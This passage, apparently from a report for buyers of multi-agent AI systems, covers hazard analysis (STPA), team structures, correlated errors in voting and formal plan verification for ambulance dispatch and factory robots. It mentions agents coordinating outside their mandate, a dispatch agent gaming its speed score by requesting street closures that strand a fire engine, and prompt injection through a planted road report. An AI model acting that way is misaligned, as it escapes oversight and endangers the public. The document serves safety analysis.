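Reports from live use are scarce. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with agents in production, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. The catalogue probably gives a skewed picture, because failures like these show up on a bill, while a wrong assumption may go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues caution that evidence from deployed systems is limited. They cite a December 2024 survey of 67 deployed agents, most of which specialised in operating computers or writing software.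 A buyer can therefore list what might go wrong, but nobody has good figures for how likely each failure is in dispatch, factory control or planning.

### Looking for unsafe combinations

Analysts using traditional safety methods consider how each part could break and what would follow. They can miss accidents in which every part works as designed. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts identify when each command that a person or machine gives would be dangerous. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a practical guide to the method.

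*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded for landing, causing the touchdown sensors to send a signal. The computer registered a landing and switched off the thruster while the craft was still in the air. The software responded correctly to the signal, but the designers had not allowed for the legs' effect on the sensors.

The same can happen with two agents. Suppose a city has a dispatch agent, which chooses ambulances and their routes, and a road-closure agent, which closes streets and updates the city's traffic map. The dispatch agent uses a copy of this map that it refreshes every five minutes.

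At 14:02, a water main bursts under Mill Street, and the road-closure agent marks the street as closed within 30 seconds. At 14:03, someone calls about a cardiac arrest. The dispatch agent's copy of the map dates from 14:00 and shows Mill Street as open, so the agent sends the nearest ambulance that way, with an estimated journey of four minutes. A crew working nearby puts up barriers by 14:05. The ambulance reaches them at 14:06, turns round, and gets to the patient at 14:12. Another ambulance could have arrived by open roads at 14:09.

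Both agents met their specifications. The road-closure agent had to update the map within a minute, and the dispatch agent had to use a map no more than five minutes old. STPA can find the problem in four steps, before either agent goes into service.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. Here, the losses are a patient dying or suffering lasting harm because help comes late, and a vehicle injuring someone in a closed street. The analysts then identify the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as an ambulance being on a route it can't complete while a patient is waiting. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns a hazard into a safety rule by stating its opposite. In this case, the rule is that every ambulance on its way to a patient must have a passable route.

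Next, the analysts draw a diagram of the control structure, which shows who controls what. The dispatch agent controls the ambulances by sending them assignments and routes, and it receives their positions. The road-closure agent controls the barriers by instructing crews, who confirm when the street is closed. A human supervisor can overrule either agent. The only link between the agents is the map, which passes information from the road-closure agent to the dispatch agent but not back. The diagram therefore shows that the road-closure agent has no information about which ambulances are heading for Mill Street.

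**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then take each command and consider four ways it could be dangerous:

| Problem with the command | Dispatch agent sends a route | Road-closure agent closes a street |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Sends no new route when a street on the current one closes | Leaves a street open above a burst main |
| Given in the wrong situation | Sends an ambulance through a closed street | Closes a street that an ambulance is using to reach a patient |
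| Too early, too late or out of order | Sends a new route after the last turning | Has the barriers put up before it updates the map |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Stops guiding the crew before it reaches the patient | Keeps a street marked as closed after it has reopened |

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a five-part form for writing these entries: the source, the type of problem, the command, the situation and the hazard. One entry could be "the road-closure agent gives an order to close Mill Street while an ambulance is using it, which leaves the ambulance on a route it can't complete". Closing the street was the right response to the burst main, and was dangerous only because the ambulance was there. Neither agent's specification mentioned closing a street while an ambulance is using it.

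**Causes.** Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might not take effect. A new route doesn't help, for example, if the terminal in the ambulance has lost its signal. In the Mill Street case, the immediate cause was the old copy of the map. The six types of failure can help the analysts find others:

| Type | How an ambulance could end up in the closed street |
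|---|---|
| Cascading error | The road-closure agent copies the wrong street name from a report, and the dispatch agent plans around the wrong street |
| Communication failure | The notice reads "closed to traffic", and the dispatch agent assumes that ambulances can pass |
| Shared model | The dispatch agent and the agent that checks its routes misread the notice in the same way |
| Conformity | The checking agent notices the closure but drops its objection after two other agents approve the route |
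| Poor model of other agents | The road-closure agent assumes that the dispatch agent learns of every closure at once |
| Mixed motives | The road-closure agent, scored on speed, skips the warning to the dispatch agent |

### From the analysis to requirements

The Mill Street analysis leads to at least three requirements. The road-closure agent must send each closure directly to the dispatch agent and get a confirmation. The dispatch agent must check every ambulance already on the road against each new closure. Each closure notice must include a fixed field that records whether emergency vehicles can pass. With these rules, the dispatch agent would have known about Mill Street before the call came in at 14:03 and could have sent the other ambulance, which would have arrived three minutes sooner.

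A new rule can create a new hazard, so the analysts have to repeat the third step for each new rule. For example, if the road-closure agent waited for a confirmation before it closed the street, a lost message could leave cars driving over a collapsing road. The agent should therefore close the street at once, then alert a human dispatcher if no confirmation arrives within, say, 30 seconds.

The organisation that combines the agents has to lead this work because a supplier may know only its own product. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) describes a similar difficulty with cooperating vehicles, which different companies may have designed. In the Mill Street case, the city should bring both suppliers together with dispatchers and road crews.

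The number of entries grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 commands could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. At 15 minutes per scenario, the analysts would need 80 hours. They can examine the commands that could injure someone before those that could only waste time.

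Language models can help list the many possible failures. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through a checklist of ways a command could go wrong. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found that they have hazards of their own, such as model calls missing from the log, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the results. If the same model runs the agents and lists their failures, it may also miss the same problems in both roles. Dispatchers and road crews should therefore write their own list before they see the model's.

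### Cooperation that nobody authorised

An STPA diagram normally shows only the links that the designers know about. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents under test at OpenAI had coordinated with one another outside their mandate in July. The list of possible failures must therefore include agents working together on something that nobody authorised, possibly through channels that nobody intended them to use.

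This can happen even when every agent stays within its own permissions. Suppose the city scores the dispatch agent on how quickly ambulances arrive. The agent learns to request that streets be closed to other traffic whenever an ambulance needs them. The road-closure agent has permission to close streets for emergencies, so it approves the requests. Ambulances arrive sooner and the dispatch agent's score improves, but a fire engine gets stuck in the diverted traffic. Nobody decided that ambulances should have priority over fire engines, and a supervisor who reviewed each agent separately might see nothing wrong.

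To find such cases, the analysts can ask what each pair of agents could do together that neither is allowed to do alone. A team of seven agents has 21 pairs, which is manageable, but also 35 possible groups of three. The analysts can limit the work by starting with the agents that control vehicles, machines, money or access rights. They should also list every place where one agent can leave text for another, including shared databases and the notes field on a job.

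### Checking the list for gaps

A team can also fail because of faults in the equipment and software it runs on. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI system into 11 layers, from hardware and power through data and monitoring to the coordination of agents. Faults can spread from one layer to another. A memory error in a processor, for example, can silently alter the numbers that make up a model, and a brief loss of power can reset a controller in the middle of a joint task. The analysts can go through the layers one at a time and add any fault that could lead to a hazard they have identified.

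Deliberate attacks also need entries. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a website or database. In the Mill Street case, an attacker could place a false instruction in a public report of a blocked road. If the road-closure agent followed it, the dispatch agent would send ambulances on a detour around an open street.

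The list will still be incomplete when testing starts. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures in a team with a fixed design are often limited in number and tend to recur. If so, each unexpected failure during testing is worth recording along with the conditions that caused it, so engineers can recreate those conditions and check that the fix works. When someone adds an agent, changes a model or gives an agent a new tool, the analysts should update the control diagram and review every entry on the list that the change affects.

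## Choosing the team's structure and its backups

A single agent avoids the misunderstandings, conformity and conflicting targets that can arise between agents in a team, so a buyer should ask the supplier to show that a team does the job better than one agent would.

The buyer can't always choose the team's structure. A fire service and an ambulance service will each bring their own agents to a disaster, a machine builder may refuse to let another company's software operate its equipment, and a drone over a flooded district may lose contact with everyone else. When the buyer can choose, several experiments that compared single agents with teams on the same tasks offer guidance.

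### Three structures in one factory

Köhle and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich ran the experiment closest to industrial control. They gave nine tasks to a single agent, a team with a coordinator and a peer-to-peer team in their simulated hexagonal factory, and ran each task ten times. The agents used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model.

The first six tasks were ordinary production. The agents had to fit blocks from one or two assembly stations, ask an operator to refill an empty magazine, recycle a plate that failed inspection, and handle two orders at once. All three structures completed every run, except that the team with a coordinator failed one of its ten runs with two orders.

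The last three tasks each contained a fault that no machine reported. The table gives the share of runs that delivered the order and the average time.

| Task | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assembly station holds only defective blocks | 20%, 1,050 s | 90%, 421 s | 100%, 227 s |
| First assembly station confirms insertions but places no blocks | 70%, 426 s | 100%, 344 s | 100%, 216 s |
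| Belt confirms a move but the plate stays put | 100%, 272 s | 50%, 673 s | 40%, 426 s |
| Average of all nine tasks | 87%, 279 s | 93%, 353 s | 93%, 163 s |

When the first assembly station held only defective blocks, the second had good ones of the same types, and the agents had to work out from repeated failed inspections that they should switch stations. The single agent did so in every run, but the coordinator usually kept sending the plate back and forth between the first station and inspection. Its failed runs used an average of about two million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, before timing out. The coordinator's instructions specified which station handled each type of block. It may have followed them too rigidly, but the experiment did not test this.

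The second fault was easier to find because inspection showed that the blocks were missing. The single agent and the peer-to-peer team recovered in all ten runs, while the team with a coordinator failed in three.

The belt fault reversed the ranking. The coordinator handled only routing and delegation, and in every run it sent the plate round the other way. The single agent also handled assembly, inspection and delivery, and it often got stuck retrying the broken move. In the peer-to-peer team, no agent oversaw the whole route, so information about the fault had to pass through several agents.

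The best structure therefore depends on which faults a factory has. Suppose a factory has ten hidden faults a month. If eight are on the belts and two involve defective blocks, then at the rates above a team with a coordinator would resolve about 8.4 of them and a single agent 5.2. If two are on the belts and eight involve defective blocks, the team would resolve about 3.6 and the single agent 8.8. Ten runs per task are too few to give exact rates, but a buyer can do the same calculation with the factory's own fault log.

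### The effect of supplying the factory's state

Köhle and colleagues also repeated the tasks without giving the single agent the factory snapshot. The average solve rate fell from 93% to 88%. It fell from 40% to 20% with the belt fault and from 100% to 90% with each of the two assembly faults. Without the snapshot, the agent had to reconstruct the factory's state from its history, so it could not easily tell whether a machine was broken or it had tracked the state incorrectly. The researchers did not repeat this test with the teams, whose agents each see only part of the history and probably depend on the snapshot even more.

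A real factory might benefit less. The snapshot came from the simulation, so it presumably showed the plate's true position even when the belt's report was false. On a real line, a tracker that relied on the belt's reports would repeat the error. The factory would need a separate source of evidence, such as a camera or a barcode reader at each station.

Some other results also depend on this set-up. The peer-to-peer team was the slowest, partly because its agents competed for one graphics card, and the central conveyor put it at a disadvantage. That team used the fewest tokens, and Köhle and colleagues suggest that a shared memory or a channel that reaches every agent could help it trace faults. It is harder to fix the coordinator's main weakness, which is that the whole team stops if the coordinator does.

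### When more agents help

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams on a much wider range of work. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, five structures and six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools and similar computing budgets.

Teams did best at financial analysis. One agent read the news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, then a coordinator combined their findings. This raised the average success rate from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1%. Teams did worst at making objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. In the team, one agent handled the recipe and another the inventory, although only the agent making the object was needed. Success fell from 56.8% to 28.2% with a coordinator, and every other team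 structure also did worse than the single agent. Across all the tasks, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

The researchers also propose a rule of thumb that a team is likely to help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt above that. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in 15 of 16 comparisons, but each covered only 20 tasks. The threshold is also uncertain. It comes from dividing the estimated effect of adding agents (0.040) by the estimated rate at which that effect shrinks as single agents improve (0.236). The first estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second is not significant once the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same set of tasks.

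The study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, 7.8-fold in decentralised teams and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong results. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for single agents and 53.7% for teams with a coordinator. The independent agents did not vote on or cross-check each other's results.

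Coordinators did limit some kinds of error. Agents failed to use information they already had in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% of cases with a coordinator alone to 12.4% in hybrid teams, where the specialists also messaged each other directly.

### Later tests of the same claims

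Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Like an emergency caller, the customer supplied information bit by bit. The team had a coordinator who spoke to the customer, an agent who operated the database and an adviser on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Its success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule most clearly predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

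However, the team was seriously handicapped because its coordinator never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its write orders exactly as given. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full test on it. The result is therefore better evidence about one poorly connected team than about coordinators in general.

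Many favourable results also come from unequal comparisons. A team of five agents makes at least five model calls, so it should be compared with a single agent that gets five attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. Teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five separate attempts without debate 74.7%.

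*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts. The exception was when the single agent could no longer make good use of its input, which is similar to the single factory agent's trouble with the belt.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that discussion cannot add information about the answer if every agent starts with the same evidence. Discussion can still give the agents more time to think, but a single agent can use that time too. A good reason to form a team is therefore that its members know different things. For example, one agent may know the state of the roads and another the number of free hospital beds.

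Discussion can even make good agents worse. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer, a the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. Each round then changes p by:

(1 − p) × a − p × b

Suppose one round of discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers (a) and spoils 10% of right ones (b). Agents that are right half the time improve to 55%. Agents that are right 95% of the time drop to 86.5%, because far more of their answers are right to begin with and can be spoiled. The break-even accuracy is a ÷ (a + b), or 67%. Real agents won't have fixed values of a and b, but a supplier can measure both rates.

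### The arithmetic of long chains

Even the simplest orders in the factory experiment needed 18 tool calls. If each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects a failure, the chance that all 18 succeed is:

0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.83

About one 18-step order in six would fail. Orders with one recycled plate need 41 calls, and only 66% of them would succeed. For 99.9% of the 18-step orders to succeed, each step would have to work 99.994% of the time, or fail about once in 18,000 steps. Testing that rate takes a very large number of runs, so simply requiring better agents is seldom practical.

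It is usually easier to catch errors before the next step. Suppose a check after each step detects 90% of failures, and the agent can then try again with the same 99% chance of success. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and 98% of the 18-step orders succeed. Retrying works only if the error is reversible. An agent can move a plate again, but it can't recover the minutes an ambulance spent driving to the wrong street. Retrying also won't help if the cause of the failure remains, such as a broken belt.

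The factory agents did recover from many small errors. The peer-to-peer team sometimes made 25 calls on an order that should take 18, but still delivered it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by dividing it into single steps. This method requires tasks that are easy to divide, and most control-room work is not.

The calculation can also be too optimistic, as it was for the four-step plans in Chen and colleagues' disaster-planning benchmark. Albayaydh and colleagues similarly found that, in other benchmarks, agents that did well on the separate parts of a task did not reliably complete the whole task. A buyer should therefore test complete orders and emergency calls, and use the formula mainly to show how much adding a step could affect reliability.

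### The arithmetic of voting

Another common backup is to have three agents make the same decision and follow the majority. If each agent errs 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

That is about a seventh of the error rate of one agent. But suppose 30% of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, such as a phrase that all three misread. That cause makes all three wrong in 1.5% of cases (30% of 5%). In the other cases, each agent errs about 3.6% of the time, which produces a wrong majority in about 0.4% of cases. The total error rate is then 1.9%, more than twice the rate for independent errors.

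Adding agents hardly helps, because the shared errors remain. With seven agents, the total error is still about 1.5%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes this limit as a floor, equal to the error rate multiplied by the fraction of errors that are shared.

The calculation assumes that all wrong agents choose the same answer, which is always true of a yes-or-no question. If there are many possible answers, wrong agents may choose different ones. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the right answer can then get the most votes even if fewer than half the agents choose it. Voting may therefore work better for reading an unclear address than for deciding whether a plan is safe.

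### How many errors models share

Measurements suggest that language models share a large part of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that compared team structures, analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

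Stronger models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. On average, each model was wrong about 8% of the time. A majority vote would have been wrong 1.8% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was wrong 6.7% of the time. Using models from three suppliers therefore removed only a small part of the errors.

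Researchers often express such overlap as a number of effective votes. For N agents with an average correlation ρ between their errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the formula is:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models were worth about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. The formula describes how much independent information the group provides but does not directly predict how often the majority will be right.

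*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried varying the agents' instructions in competition mathematics by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and concluded that this did not work. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared few errors, so combining them increased the number of effective votes to 3.8. The mixed group did best on one dataset, but on another it was wrong more often than the three strong models alone (8.5% of the time instead of 6.7%), because the weak models made many more mistakes.

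A majority vote of many models can even be less accurate than the best single model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

### The same problem in human-written software

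Engineers met this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then taking the majority result. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification.

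The researchers then ran each version on a million test cases. Most were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1%. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed, and in a few cases eight did. This was far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently, because programmers who had never met had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

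A vote between such programs can still be worthwhile, because it catches the errors they don't share. But it is a mistake to multiply their failure rates as if the programs failed independently. A supplier who claims that three agents with a 5% error rate achieve 0.7% by voting should have to show how often the agents fail together on the buyer's own cases.

A backup that works differently from the agent it backs up usually shares fewer causes of failure with it. Suppose an inspection agent passes 5% of the plates with missing blocks, and a scale that weighs each plate misses 2% of such plates for unrelated reasons. If a plate must pass both checks, only 0.1% of the faulty plates get through. The factory also gets more false alarms, because either check can reject a good plate. A dispatch centre might similarly use a map program to reject addresses that do not exist.

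### When it takes four agents to tolerate one

Voting is also harder without a trusted coordinator to count the votes, because a faulty or hacked agent can tell different things to different members. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) showed that, with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when up to f of them may behave in any way. A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one such agent and seven to tolerate two.

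The reason is clear when three agents must agree on whether a bridge is open. Agent A tells B that it is open and tells C that it is closed. C then tells B that it heard the opposite. B can't tell whether A sent conflicting messages or C is misreporting A's message. Adding a fourth agent, D, lets B, C and D each compare three versions of A's message. If A is faulty, B, C and D all have the same three versions and can apply the same majority rule. If only C is faulty, B and D each still have two true versions against one false one.

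Many systems need fewer than 3f + 1 copies. One spare is enough for a computer that visibly stops. Three copies can cover a computer that gives a wrong answer, provided a trusted component counts the votes. Unforgeable digital signatures can also reduce the number, but only if messages arrive within a known time. Using 3f + 1 copies is worthwhile mainly when several organisations share a system, none of them will trust another to run it, and an attacker might take over one of the computers.

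The protocol does not prevent shared mistakes, because the proof holds only if no more than f members are faulty. If four agents on the same model all misread "closed to traffic" as allowing ambulances through, four members are faulty, not one, and they will agree on the wrong route even though the protocol runs as designed.

Language models also fit poorly into such a group, since two agents that are working correctly may give different answers to the same question. The method suits ordinary programs better. For example, several emergency services could use four servers in different buildings to keep the record of who has authority over each vehicle. The agents could read this record and request changes, but the servers would apply fixed rules to decide whether to accept them.

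### A rule of choice

A buyer should first test a single agent with the same tools, time limit and number of model calls, including repeated attempts, as the proposed team. The buyer should accept the team only if it does clearly better on complete tasks, including tasks with hidden faults. The table gives starting points. Its first three rows are based mainly on simulations and benchmarks, and the last three on the arithmetic above and older computing research.

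| Kind of task | Structure to try first | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that each depend on the last, such as one order passing through a few machines | Single agent | A sensor check after each step |
| Separate studies that can run at the same time, such as flood, transport and housing | Coordinator with specialists | A person who can take over from the coordinator, using its records |
| Sharing routes or vehicles across a whole network | Coordinator with a view of the network, using an ordinary scheduling program | A second copy of the scheduler and a manual method |
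| Local work where connections may fail, such as drones searching a flooded area | Peer-to-peer team with fixed message formats | A standing rule for each agent that loses contact |
| Yes-or-no decisions about safety or quality | One strong model | A sensor, calculation or person, instead of more votes |
| A record shared by organisations that do not fully trust one another | Ordinary software on 3f + 1 computers | A separate copy that people can read |

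One system may need several of these structures. In an ambulance centre, a single agent could turn each call into a structured record, a scheduling program could propose which vehicle to send, and ordinary servers could track who commands each crew. The buyer should repeat the comparison whenever a much better model becomes available, because a single agent may then be able to do work that once needed a team.

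## Checking a joint plan before it is carried out

Whichever structure a buyer chooses, the agents' joint plan can be unsafe even if each action in it is safe on its own. For example, one robot arm can safely lower a gear onto an assembly board and a second arm can safely lower a pin onto the same board a minute later, but the arms will collide if they do this at the same moment.

### How safe actions become unsafe together

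Some conflicts arise because agents share something that only one of them can use at a time, such as the assembly board or an ambulance. Others come from the order of the work, as when one robot fastens a cover before another has put in the gear beneath it. Timing can cause harm even when the order is right. A robot that takes two seconds longer than expected to leave the board may still be there when the next one arrives.

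Reading the plan carefully is seldom enough to find these conflicts, because a reviewer will picture only a few of the orders in which the robots' steps could happen. A plan usually fixes the order of each robot's own steps but not how the steps of different robots interleave. Two robots with ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three such robots in more than five trillion.

Formal verification reduces the number of cases to check because many of these sequences lead to the same situation. If one robot has completed four steps and the other six, the order in which they did so usually doesn't matter. Each robot can have completed zero to ten steps, so software has to examine only 11 × 11 = 121 situations for two robots and 1,331 for three.

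### The Penn State method

Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, applied this idea to robots that assemble printed parts. A language-model agent writes the plan for a product, and a central controller checks it before any robot moves. The researchers, at Pennsylvania State University, describe a process with six steps:

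1. An operator writes the safety rules in ordinary language.
2. A language model sorts each rule into fixed fields, such as the part, the robot, the event and the location. The controller uses these to build a formula in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. An expert checks the formula.
3. Software turns the formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with the permitted moves between them. At least one state means that the plan has broken the rule.
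4. The agent writes the plan as a list of tasks and states which tasks must finish before each one starts. Software turns this list into another automaton, whose states record what every robot is doing.
5. A search program moves through the two automata together, following every order in which the tasks could start and finish. It repeats the search for each rule.
6. If the search reaches a broken rule, the controller sends the agent the plan, the rule and the events that led there, known as a counterexample. The agent then proposes a repair, and the controller checks the new plan. The agent gets up to five attempts.

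### Tracing a plan by hand

A simplified version of the researchers' smallest scenario shows how the search works. One robot brings a small gear to the assembly board and another brings a pin. The ordering rule is that the pin must move before the gear:

¬gear_moves U pin_moves

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the gear does not move until the pin does. A mutual-exclusion rule, added here for illustration, forbids both robots from placing parts at the same time:

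G ¬(gear_placing ∧ pin_placing)

G means "always" and ∧ means "and".

The ordering rule's automaton has three states: undecided, kept and broken. It starts in the undecided state and changes to kept if the pin moves first, or to broken if the gear does. A plan that ends with the rule undecided also fails, because "until" requires the pin to move eventually. The exclusion rule's automaton has only two states, kept and broken.

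Each robot goes through four stages: waiting, carrying, placing and finished. A robot is finished once it has placed its part and withdrawn its arm. The two robots therefore have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states.

Suppose the agent's first plan lists each robot's steps but doesn't link one robot's steps to the other's. The search starts with both robots waiting and finds that the gear robot could set off first, which breaks the ordering rule after a single event. The search for the exclusion rule also finds a violation, because both robots could set off and end up placing at the same time.

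The controller sends both counterexamples back, but the agent repairs only the order. In the new plan, the gear robot may not set off until the pin has reached the board. The pin robot's head start might seem enough to keep the two apart, but the next search finds this sequence:

| Event | Gear robot | Pin robot | Ordering rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Waiting | Waiting | Undecided | Kept |
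| Pin robot sets off | Waiting | Carrying | Kept | Kept |
| Pin robot reaches the board | Waiting | Placing | Kept | Kept |
| Gear robot sets off | Carrying | Placing | Kept | Kept |
| Gear robot reaches the board | Placing | Placing | Kept | Broken |

This happens if the pin robot is slow, for instance because the pin sticks. The agent therefore adds another link that lets the gear robot start placing only after the pin robot has finished. The robots can now reach only eight of the 16 joint states. None of the eight breaks a rule, and every possible sequence ends with both parts in place, so the controller accepts the plan.

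### What the checks achieved

Lim and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of three scenarios, with GPT-5 as the language model. For comparison, they had the same model write plans when given the safety rules in ordinary language, with no formal check.

| Robots, parts, rules | Rules kept without the check | Rules kept with the check | Average repair attempts | States explored | Average checking time |
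|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 170 | 0.10 s |
| 3, 4, 3 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 | 1,378 | 1.53 s |
| 4, 6, 4 | 50% | 86.25% | 3.9 | 14,618 | 25.46 s |

The check clearly helped, but these percentages measure how often plans kept individual rules, not how many plans were completely safe. In the largest scenario, 20 plans with four rules each give 80 results, so 86.25% means 11 violations. These could be spread over 11 plans or concentrated in three, so the share of completely safe plans was between 45% and 85%. In the smallest scenario it was 85% or 90%. A buyer should ask for the share of plans that keep every rule, because one broken rule is enough to cause a collision.

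Lim and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the language model rather than to the search. The model had to interpret the counterexample and write a better plan, and it did not always manage this within five attempts.

### Why larger plans take much longer

Between the smallest and largest scenarios, the number of robots doubled, but the number of explored states grew 86-fold and the checking time about 255-fold, mainly because each added robot multiplies the number of joint states. If each robot can be idle, moving to a part, picking it up, transporting it or placing it, two robots have 25 joint states, four have 625 and ten have nearly ten million. The search also has to combine these joint states with the states of the rules, which increases the total further.

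If each further increase in size lengthened checking time by the same factor as the last one, the next larger plan would take about seven minutes to check, and the one after that about two hours. Three scenarios are too few for a reliable forecast, so a buyer should measure checking time on the largest plan the factory expects to use.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that existing systems have verified plans of 5 to 30 actions. An order with a recycled plate in the simulated hexagonal factory would take more than 30. The review also explains that checking several agents together belongs to a harder class of mathematical problem than checking one. Faster computers will therefore be of only limited help.

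Some useful checks are fast because they cover less. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which examines an agent system's fixed workflow rather than the plan for a particular order. It checked workflows with up to 5,000 nodes (steps and connection points) in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows tested, 55% failed a rule about human approval. A buyer can run such a check before the team goes into service and again after every change to the workflow.

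### When five repairs are not enough

A specification must state what happens to a plan that still breaks a rule after the last repair. In most factories, the safe response is to reject it. The check has already found the violation, so the controller can stop the plan before it reaches the machines.

A strict controller reduces availability. In the largest Penn State scenario, it would have refused between three and 11 of the 20 plans. When it refuses a plan, the factory needs a fallback, such as the last approved plan, a conventional scheduling program or an engineer.

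Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, describe a system that commits to nothing new in a cycle if no proposal passes the check. If a fault has disrupted part of the work and no repair passes, the system marks that part as blocked and keeps its other commitments, so one stuck order need not stop the whole factory.

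Allowing more repairs recovers lost availability but also lets through more dangerous plans. Suppose each attempt is independent, with a 50% chance of being safe, a 48% chance of breaking a written rule, and a 2% chance of being dangerous in a way that no rule covers. With one attempt, the factory gets a plan for 52% of its orders, and 2% of orders get a dangerous one. With up to five repairs, it gets a plan for almost 99% of orders, but 3.8% get a dangerous one. The factory should therefore record how many repairs each plan needed and have an engineer review those that needed many.

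### Whether the rules are right

The check is reliable only if its formulas express what the operator meant. Lim and colleagues assume that they do and that an expert has confirmed this. The assumption matters because language models often write valid formulas with the wrong meaning.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), Ma, Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two aerospace systems to translate into logical formulas. It translated only 49 (43.8%) correctly. It found 98.5% of the individual facts but often connected them wrongly. For example, it missed that "unless" meant "until one of these things happens". The researchers' own method, in which a language model breaks up the sentence and fixed rules assemble the formula, translated 88.4% correctly.

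Newer models do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, five times each. The best, GPT 5.2, translated a requirement correctly on a single attempt 83% of the time. But across all six models, only 17% of translations were correct for a rule that allowed manual override except under two conditions, and only 27% for a rule that let the person who started a call talk while everyone else could only listen.

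Emergency services have many rules with exceptions like these. A reasonable-looking formula for "Ambulances may leave their district except during a flood alert" would be "if there is no flood alert, ambulances may leave". But this formula places no restriction on ambulances during an alert, so a plan that sends them all away then would pass the check.

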